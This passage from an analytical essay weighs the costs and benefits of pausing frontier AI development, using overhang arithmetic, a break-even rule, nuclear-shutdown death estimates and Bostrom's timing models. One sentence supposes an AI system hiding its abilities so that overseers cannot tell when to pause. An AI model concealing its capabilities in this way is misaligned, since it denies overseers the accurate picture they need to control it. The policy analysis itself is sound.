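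It is hard to say which of these forces would be stronger, but judging by the historical record, rivalry would probably matter most in the first years and the new industry later. A loosely enforced pause among rivals would probably collapse early, while one strict enough to survive its first few years could be very hard to end.

### Overhang in AI

An overhang in AI could build up mainly from chips and algorithms. Bostrom fears that both would keep improving during a pause, and that the resulting leap would be more dangerous than steady progress, partly because people would have had no practice with the intermediate systems. In an extreme case, the pause would last until dangerous models could run on home computers, where no government could control them.

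The size of the overhang depends on which inputs the pause doesn't restrict. Suppose the computing power a fixed budget buys doubles every two and a half years, and better algorithms double what developers can do with it every nine months.

| Pause | Growth in what a fixed budget can train |
|---|---|
| Six weeks, with both inputs improving as before | About 15 per cent |
| Ten years, with both improving as before | About 165,000-fold |
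| Ten years, with algorithms doubling only every three years | About 160-fold |
| Ten years, with algorithms slowed in the same way and chips frozen | About 10-fold |

These figures only illustrate the arithmetic, since nobody knows how fast algorithms would improve during a real pause. They show how developers could make within months an advance that would otherwise have been spread over ten years. They do not show that AI would end up more advanced than it would have been without the pause.

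Short delays leave almost no overhang, but they show how one forms. Anthropic has continued smaller-scale research while its training run is delayed, and UA.News reports that this will make up for only some of the lost time.

Overhangs have likely been rare partly because demand for the inputs fell. That would not fully apply to a pause on training alone, because people would go on using existing models and companies would keep paying for faster and cheaper chips. Jet engines similarly kept improving while racing cars did not.

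AI has already had something like an overhang. Neural networks attracted little money for much of the late twentieth century, while video game makers paid for ever better graphics chips. In 2012 researchers trained a neural network on two gaming chips and easily won a leading image recognition competition, and the field then grew very quickly. The parallel with a pause is imperfect, because no government had halted neural network research, and researchers had also gained better methods and much more data in the meantime. But it is a closer precedent than racing cars, and it makes a leap after a long AI pause look more plausible than the record of other industries does.

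The hardwired pause would limit this by keeping training chips out of production and retiring the old ones. Developers would have no stock of unused chips to switch on when the pause ended, and redesigning the chips and converting the factories would take time. Maas's idea of steering investment in hardware works the same way. The disadvantage is path dependence, because after ten years the suppliers, software and engineers would all have adapted to chips that cannot train AI models. A government that used these methods to reduce the risk of a sudden leap would also make the pause more expensive to end.

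Governments could instead lift the pause in stages. If the inputs had improved 160-fold and officials let training runs grow only threefold a year, developers would need nearly five years to use up the difference. That would give people time to adjust, but inspectors would have to keep working throughout, and every annual increase would give opponents another chance to stop the process.

### Would a pause give society time to adapt?

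Advocates reply that losing some progress is worth it because a society needs time when a technology changes faster than the rules governing it. Amodei makes a version of this argument for slowing down. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability, spent on making models safer, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, and that the public needs more time to decide how to use AI. Eichengreen and colleagues want a far longer delay. They argue that countries could still profit from existing models while avoiding overwhelming disruption, and propose internationally governed "scientific preserves" where researchers could keep using chips that can train models (Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*).

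Past halts show that people can use the extra time well, as the residents' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, did with recombinant DNA, or waste it, as the Swiss parliament did when it didn't act on the research into GM crops. The Cambridge board had a definite question to answer and a city council waiting for its advice. Amodei's 2023 objection, that nobody knew what to do with the extra time, applies to any pause without a definite question and a body waiting for the answer.

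A ten-year pause would give schools, employers and courts time to catch up with the AI models of 2026, but they would learn little about stronger ones, because none would exist outside the preserves. Bostrom worries about this because people learn to live with a technology by meeting it in gradually more powerful forms. That is a reason to slow development rather than halt it, provided companies can be trusted, or forced, to keep to the slower pace. He also expects a pause to improve safety more if it comes late, when researchers can study the dangerous system itself.

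The experts surveyed in 2025 about a moratorium on digital minds raised a similar objection when they warned of losing the chance to experiment gradually. They also feared that a halt would become permanent or drive research underground. These fears were predictions, but the record of other halts gives reason to take both seriously.

The experts were considering a moratorium on digital minds, which would be harder to police than a pause on frontier training. Inspectors can count chips, but there is no agreed test for whether a computer system has experiences. A company might create a digital mind without meaning to, and a researcher might create one with a modest amount of hardware. Underground research is therefore a greater concern for digital minds than for frontier models, at least while frontier models remain expensive to train. A moratorium on digital minds could also deprive people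 of more gradual experience. During a pause on frontier training, people could still learn from today's models, but if a moratorium began before anyone had created a digital mind, they would have none to learn from.

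## How should lasting harms be weighed against the risks a pause prevents?

A pause on advanced AI might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also leave behind distrust, lost skills or a ban that never ends. A government would have to measure these outcomes in one unit to compare them, and nobody knows how to do that well. A simple accounting rule can still show which disagreements matter most.

### A break-even rule

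A pause is worthwhile if

Δp·V > cT + qL + H/(r + d)

Weighing a pause means comparing its expected benefit with the sum of the harm from delay, the risk that the pause never ends, and the after-effects.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| Δp | Fall in the probability of catastrophe because of the pause | To be found |
| V | Loss if the catastrophe happens | 1,000 |
| c | Cost of delay per year | 2 |
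| T | Length of the pause in years | 3 |
| q | Chance that the pause becomes an indefinite halt | 0.05 |
| L | Extra loss if it does | 200 |
| H | Yearly harm from after-effects when the pause ends | 1 |
| r | Yearly rate at which people discount future harm | 0.02 |
| d | Yearly rate at which after-effects fade | 0.08 |

The unit is arbitrary, so only the ratios matter. With these values, a catastrophe is as bad as 500 years of ordinary delay.

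In the last term, an after-effect that begins at H shrinks to H·e^(−dt) after t years, and discounting reduces its present value to H·e^(−(r+d)t). The sum over all future years is H/(r + d), which is 1/0.1, or 10. The after-effects therefore count as much as ten years of harm at the initial level.

The right side comes to 6 + 10 + 10 = 26. Dividing by V gives a break-even Δp of 2.6 percentage points, so the pause is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from, say, 10 per cent to below 7.4 per cent.

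| Change to the example | Total cost | Break-even Δp, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 2.6 |
| The pause lasts six years | 32 | 3.2 |
| An indefinite halt is four times as bad (L = 800) | 56 | 5.6 |
| After-effects never fade (d = 0) | 66 | 6.6 |
| After-effects are good (H = −1) | 6 | 0.6 |

Doubling a pause's planned length makes little difference here. Whether the after-effects fade matters much more, and past halts suggest a very wide range for d. Hesitancy after the AstraZeneca suspensions mostly disappeared within weeks, while people in heavily watched East German counties were still less trusting more than a decade after the Stasi closed.

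Good after-effects lower the break-even point, and could in principle make a pause worthwhile even if it prevented no catastrophe. A pause that left behind a competent regulator might almost be worthwhile for that reason alone. But a government that expects such a benefit should consider whether it could get it without a pause, as Britain did when it created its embryo authority.

A pause could also affect the chances of a later one. Suppose a second pause, at a more dangerous moment, would lower the risk by 5 percentage points and cause another 26 units of harm. If the risk reduction is worth 50 units, the second pause has a net value of 24. If a premature first pause used up public patience and made the second impossible, it would have to make up for that loss too, and the risk reduction it needs to break even would rise from 2.6 to 5 percentage points. If it made the second pause only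 25 percentage points less likely, it would need a reduction of 3.2 points. But the first pause could also provide practice that makes a second easier to arrange. If that made the second 25 percentage points more likely, the first would need a reduction of only 2 points.

After-effects occur only if the pause ends, so a more careful version of the rule would multiply the last term by 1 − q, which here reduces it from 10 to 9.5. A bigger problem is that Δp could be negative. If the work moved to less careful developers, or an overhang made the restart more dangerous, the pause would increase the risk it was meant to reduce.

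### What two nuclear shutdowns cost

The harm from delay is the easiest part of the rule to measure, at least for a technology that people already use. Economists have estimated how many deaths followed the closure of reactors in Germany and Japan after the Fukushima accident.

Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha studied the German closures in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*. They used hourly records from power plants and a machine-learning model to estimate how those plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost output. In the 2019 version of the paper, they estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year and that the total cost was about $12 billion a year. The version published in 2022 gives a lower range of €3 billion to €8 billion, but deaths from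 pollution still account for most of the cost.

The closures also removed some risk of a nuclear accident. To offset the estimated deaths from the pollution they caused, they would have had to prevent 1,100 expected accident deaths a year. That would require, for example, an 11 per cent chance each year of an accident that killed 10,000 people, far above any serious estimate for German reactors.

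The German figure has weaknesses. The economists calculated the 1,100 deaths from pollution levels and earlier research on how pollution affects health, so nobody can identify the people who died. Their money estimates depend heavily on the value they put on a life. They also compared the closures with a Germany that kept its reactors running, although the country had already planned to retire them gradually before the 2011 moratorium led to a faster phase-out. Germany could have caused fewer deaths by closing coal plants first.

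Japan's shutdown was a de facto moratorium. After the accident, reactors that closed for routine inspections could not restart, and by May 2012 none was running. Two operated for about a year from that summer, but no reactor restarted under the new safety rules until August 2015.

Power companies replaced nuclear energy with imported fossil fuels, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38 per cent in some regions. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi found that people used less electricity as a result, and more of them died when it was very cold. They estimated at least 1,280 additional deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 large cities, which contain 28 per cent of the population. If the rest of the country had suffered equally, there would have been about 4,600. For comparison, they cited an estimate of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation around the plant. Radiation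 had killed few people, if any.

This estimate includes only deaths from cold, not any from the additional air pollution. But it may overstate the shutdown's effect, because the government and power companies were also urging people to save electricity, and fuel prices and the exchange rate affected bills. Scaling up from large cities to the whole country is risky, since rural homes and their residents differ. Even so, prices rose most in regions that had relied most on nuclear power, as one would expect if the shutdown was largely responsible.

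Most of these deaths belong under the cost of delay, because they stop when the reactors restart or cleaner power replaces the reactors. They show that a precaution can kill people who never learn that it affected them. They do not provide a value of c for AI, because a pause on training new models would leave existing ones running, whereas Germany and Japan switched off plants already supplying homes.

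### The precautionary principle

Neidell and colleagues called the first version of their paper *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*. The mildest form of the principle allows governments to act against a serious danger before scientists have proved that it exists. The Rio Declaration, adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference, applies this form to the environment and limits it to cost-effective measures. Stronger versions would forbid an activity until its backers show that it is safe.

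The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids everything, including the precaution itself. Keeping a reactor open risks an accident, but closing it risks deaths from pollution or cold, and nobody can prove either choice safe. Sunstein thinks people believe the principle gives clear advice because they notice only some of the dangers. They can easily picture a recent accident, but tend to overlook smoke from the coal plants that replace nuclear power because it is familiar. People also tend to feel a loss more strongly than a missed gain of the same size.

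His criticism applies to a strong precautionary case for pausing AI. Developing superintelligence could kill everyone, but halting it could prevent cures for diseases that will otherwise kill millions. The precautionary principle alone gives no reason to count the first danger and ignore the second.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner offered a narrower principle in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). Drawing on John Rawls, he argued that it can be reasonable to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but only when people have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the safe option, and could not accept some of the outcomes the alternatives might bring. He added that the dangers must be realistic, so that nobody can invoke the principle against any threat they imagine. Sunstein himself accepts something similar for catastrophes whose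 probability nobody can estimate, provided people also consider the precaution's own drawbacks.

Gardiner's version avoids paralysis because it rarely applies. It would not have justified the German closures, since engineers can estimate the risk of a reactor accident and the alternative was harmful too. A pause on AI fits better, because researchers disagree widely about the probability of catastrophe. But people who hope that AI will cure ageing would deny that the second condition is met, because they care a great deal about what they could gain.

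The case for a pause also depends on how safe the world would be without the technology. The blogger Scott Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20 per cent, but gave a future without AI at least a 50 per cent chance of death or severe decline within a century. He mainly feared engineered diseases, economic stagnation and rising authoritarianism. In a reply for AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger says he thinks this view of a future without AI is far too gloomy. He cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of existential risk over the next century, which are about 1 in 30 for biological threats and 1 in a million for asteroids. He also expects the typical person to be much richer in 100 years, even without advanced AI.

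This dispute is partly about the size of L. The following estimates assume that AI would have removed the danger completely, and they leave out any other losses from an indefinite halt. Treating Alexander's 50 per cent as the chance of a loss as bad as V gives an L of 500 and a break-even Δp of 4.1 percentage points. Ord's 1 in 30 gives an L of about 33 and a break-even Δp of about 1.8 points. Alexander's figure includes decline as well as death, so 500 is probably too high even on his view. He also believes that short, carefully designed pauses could improve the odds a lot.

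### Option value

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) gave a different reason for caution in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. They considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how much people will value it undeveloped. A developer can always build later, but nobody can easily restore a forest after clearing it. Waiting therefore has additional value if people will know more later, even for someone who cares only about average outcomes. Claude Henry independently reached a similar result the same year.

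Suppose a technology is equally likely to be safe, with a benefit of 100, or dangerous, with a loss of 60. Launching it immediately has an expected value of 50 − 30 = 20. Waiting causes a loss of 10, but researchers learn during the wait whether the technology is safe, and people launch it only if it is. Waiting therefore has an expected value of 50 − 10 = 40, which is 20 more than launching immediately, even though an immediate launch also has a positive expected value.

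Nobody can undo the release of a hostile superintelligence, which seems to support a pause. But waiting can also have irreversible results: people die who might have lived, research teams disperse, and the halt itself may become permanent. If the wait had a 40 per cent chance of never ending, its value would be 0.6 × 50 − 10 = 20, the same as launching immediately. Above 40 per cent, immediate launch would be better.

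Waiting also has option value only if people learn something. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the pause becomes permanent, and that people will launch the technology anyway if they learn nothing. Waiting is worthwhile only if researchers have at least a 39 per cent chance of finding the answer. A pause with no research programme, or with one whose findings politicians ignore, could easily fail this test.

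Robert Pindyck described a similar conflict in climate policy in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (2000). Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, which favours acting early, but a country cannot recover money spent on equipment to reduce them, which favours waiting. Arrow and Fisher's result gives a clear answer when only one choice is irreversible, but when both choices risk irreversible losses, somebody still has to estimate the size and probability of those losses.

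### Economic models of delay

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model an economy in which industries can adopt a new technology that is more productive than the old one but might cause a disaster. If it does, some of the industries that adopted it cannot switch back. The longer the technology goes without a disaster, the more confident people become that none will happen.

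The best policy in this model is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. Unregulated companies adopt it too quickly if other people bear part of the damage. Faster improvement in the technology can even be a reason to adopt it more slowly. If the damage grows with the technology's power, rapid improvement could lead to a much worse disaster, so it is worth learning more before relying on the technology.

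Gradual adoption is different from a halt, and it is better suited to ordinary misuse of AI than to the danger that many supporters of a pause fear. A hospital can try an AI system before power grid operators do, but a single company could create a dangerous superintelligence in its own laboratory, however few industries had adopted AI. The model may also be too optimistic about learning in this case, because several safe years with weaker systems would provide little evidence about a danger that appears only above a certain level of ability.

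In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones considered how long society should run AI before stopping for good. In his simplest example, AI raises incomes by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone.

The answer depends heavily on how much people value extra income once they are rich. Jones first assumes that well-being equals 6 plus the natural logarithm of income, with income starting at 1. Each year of AI then adds 0.1 to well-being, however rich people are. It also carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction, so the expected loss is 1 per cent of well-being, which is 0.06 at the start and rises as people get richer. The yearly gain and the expected loss become equal after 40 years, when incomes have grown about 55-fold and the cumulative chance of extinction has reached 33 per cent.

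If the value of additional income falls faster, so that well-being is 7 − 1/*income*, well-being still starts at 6 but can never exceed 7, however rich people become. Society should then stop after about four and a half years, when incomes are 57 per cent higher and the total risk of extinction has reached 4.4 per cent. The two assumptions lead to very different policies, although the growth and the danger are the same under both.

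Jones also found that people should accept far more risk if AI lengthens their lives. Extra income becomes less valuable as people get richer, but an additional healthy year may not. If a successful AI doubled everyone's remaining lifespan, a person who valued all years equally would accept up to a 50 per cent chance of immediate death.

His basic model gives no reason to pause for a limited time, because it assumes the yearly danger stays the same whether people wait or not. It therefore leaves out the basis of most proposals for a pause, which is the hope that researchers would use the time to make AI safer.

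### When would a pause help most?

Longer lives and safety research are both central to Nick Bostrom's 2026 model of when superintelligence would be best for people alive now. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. He starts with a choice between launching immediately and never launching. He assumes that people have on average about 40 years left, but that a successful superintelligence would keep their yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, giving them about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. If AI gave people only 20 additional years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

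He then allows people to wait while safety research reduces the danger. Let *m*₀ be the yearly chance of dying before superintelligence, which he sets at 1/40, and *m*₁ the chance afterwards, 1/1,400. If research reduces the risk of catastrophe at a continuous rate *s*, people gain by waiting until that risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *s*)

Beyond that point, more people would die during another year of waiting than the added safety would save. If research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, *s* is about 0.105, and the best plan is to launch when the chance of killing everyone reaches the threshold of 18.6 per cent. The table gives some of the best delays that Bostrom calculated.

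| Yearly fall in the risk | 5% risk now | 20% risk now | 50% risk now | 80% risk now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays are best only when the danger is great and research progresses slowly but steadily. This is because very fast research is soon finished, and waiting achieves little if research is very slow.

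The best length of delay depends heavily on the assumptions. For a 20 per cent risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, the best delay rises from 8 months to 2.6 years if people discount the future by 3 per cent a year. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best delay is zero.

The model also exaggerates how many people die during a short delay. It converts 40 remaining years of life into a constant yearly risk, so 2.5 per cent of people die every year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75 per cent of the world's population. Most people alive are young enough to survive a wait of several years. Using 0.75 per cent raises the best delay in the same example from 8 months to about 11 years. The true answer would be somewhat lower, because today's population would become more likely to die as it aged, but it would still be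 measured in years.

#### Short and late

Bostrom's more detailed model favours a pause after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they release it widely. Until that system exists, safety researchers have to work on weaker ones. Once it does, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their research. He expects rapid progress at first, then diminishing returns.

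In one of his scenarios, safety work lowers the risk by 5 per cent a year before such a system exists. Once the system exists, safety work lowers the risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, 25 per cent a year for the next year, and 5 per cent a year for five years after that. Waiting sixteen months would reduce a 20 per cent risk to about 18.7 per cent if the wait came before the system existed, and to about 10.5 per cent if it came after.

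Timing could decide whether a pause passes the accounting rule. With the invented figures used earlier, a 16-month pause must lower the risk by about 2.3 percentage points to break even. The late pause passes easily because it lowers the risk by 9.5 points, but the early pause fails because it lowers the risk by only 1.3 points.

In most of the scenarios Bostrom tries, the best late pause lasts between a few months and a few years. In many of them, he also favors faster development up to the dangerous stage, to save more of the people now dying and to reach the period of rapid safety research sooner.

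A commenter on Bostrom's paper compared this to accelerating towards a cliff and pulling the handbrake at the last moment. The worry is fair, because nobody has measured the assumed burst of safety progress, and a late pause depends on recognising the right moment and being able to stop. A company with rivals a few months behind may be unable to wait, and a system that hides its abilities could make the moment hard to recognise. Governments would need inspectors, legal powers and agreed tests before that point, and might have to slow development earlier to get them ready. Bostrom also warns that powerful AI could make the world more dangerous during the pause, for example by helping people make biological weapons, which would favour a shorter pause.

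He would rather base the launch date on evidence than fix it in advance. In another version of the model, the new system's risk is unknown at first and could be any of seven values from 1 to 99 per cent. Researchers run a test each time their work has reduced the risk by another fifth, and a system with a 30 per cent risk fails such a test 30 per cent of the time. Repeated passes lead to an earlier launch, while repeated failures lead to a longer delay. The pause can therefore end once the test results are good enough. But the tests help only if the people in charge act on the results, and they would rarely distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one.

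### Future generations

All of this counts only people alive now. In his earlier essay *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom considered everyone who might ever live. An advanced civilisation could spread through space and support an enormous number of happy lives, so each year of delay would prevent a huge number of them. But he concluded that a utilitarian should try to make technological development as safe as possible rather than as fast as possible.

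The reason is that such a civilisation could last for billions of years. If it lasted one billion, a year's delay would lose one billionth of its value, while a 1 percentage point higher chance of extinction would lose a hundredth in expectation. Preventing that increase would therefore be worth a delay of up to 10 million years.

The two papers give opposite advice mainly because they count different people. The 2003 argument treats possible future lives as equal in importance to existing ones, does not discount the distant future, and assumes a delayed civilisation would be as good as an earlier one. On those assumptions, the deaths of everyone now alive would hardly matter if humanity survived. The 2026 model has the opposite problem, since it gives no weight to the children and grandchildren who would never be born if humanity went extinct.

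Counting future generations makes V enormous, but it can make L enormous too, so it does not necessarily justify a pause. If an indefinite halt lasted forever and prevented most of what humanity could achieve, L might be nearly as large as V. The harm from delay and ordinary after-effects would then be negligible, and the rule would simplify to Δp > q. A pause with a 5 per cent chance of becoming permanent would have to lower the risk of extinction by more than 5 percentage points.

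However, a ban is much easier to reverse than extinction. If people living under an apparently permanent ban had a 90 per cent chance of eventually lifting it, even if it took several centuries, L would be about a tenth of V and the break-even point would fall to half a percentage point. So for someone who cares mainly about the distant future, the chance that a ban lasts forever matters far more than whether it overruns by 20 years.

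Most people probably care about both existing and future people, and even a small concern for future people changes Bostrom's results a great deal. Another commenter on Bostrom's paper recalculated the simple model for people willing to give up 10 per cent of their expected lifespan to make later generations safer. With a 20 per cent risk falling by 10 per cent a year, the delay rose from 8 months to 11 years, and their life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to about 1,008.

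The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects to Bostrom publishing the calculation for existing people first and leaving future generations for later work. He fears that politicians and AI executives will treat the results as advice, even though Bostrom says they do not by themselves support any policy. Häggström also thinks the model misrepresents existing people because they care about more than the length and quality of their lives. He expects that most would be appalled by an offer of a thousand-year life in exchange for even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030. This is a guess, but Bostrom's assumption that people would trade their lives in this way is also untested.

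Another commenter was troubled that the model rates very different outcomes as equal. Each person faces the same odds of dying in a launch with a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone as in a launch certain to kill 97 per cent of people. Most people would call the second monstrous, and the first is arguably worse because it might leave no survivors to rebuild. Bostrom replied that the 97 per cent figure shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not what risk is acceptable. He added that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the odds of death are the same.

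Other critics asked why the model gives everyone a longer life, when the rich might keep the treatments for themselves, and why it leaves out outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude. Several pointed to other ways of saving lives, including research on ageing. Bostrom agrees that progress in that research would favour a longer wait. If medicine were about to cut deaths from ageing sharply without superintelligence, most people now alive could survive a wait of decades for a safer launch.

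### Who should decide?

Averages also hide conflicts between people. A healthy 20-year-old can wait for a safer launch, while someone with a terminal illness may have only months. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor generally have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch, and that a policy giving priority to the worst off should therefore favour shorter delays. The argument holds only if they would share in the benefits.

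Häggström criticises Bostrom for ignoring consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence. A majority might still vote to take a risk that the minority considers intolerable. If it chose a long pause instead, it would be deciding for people who will die before the pause ends.
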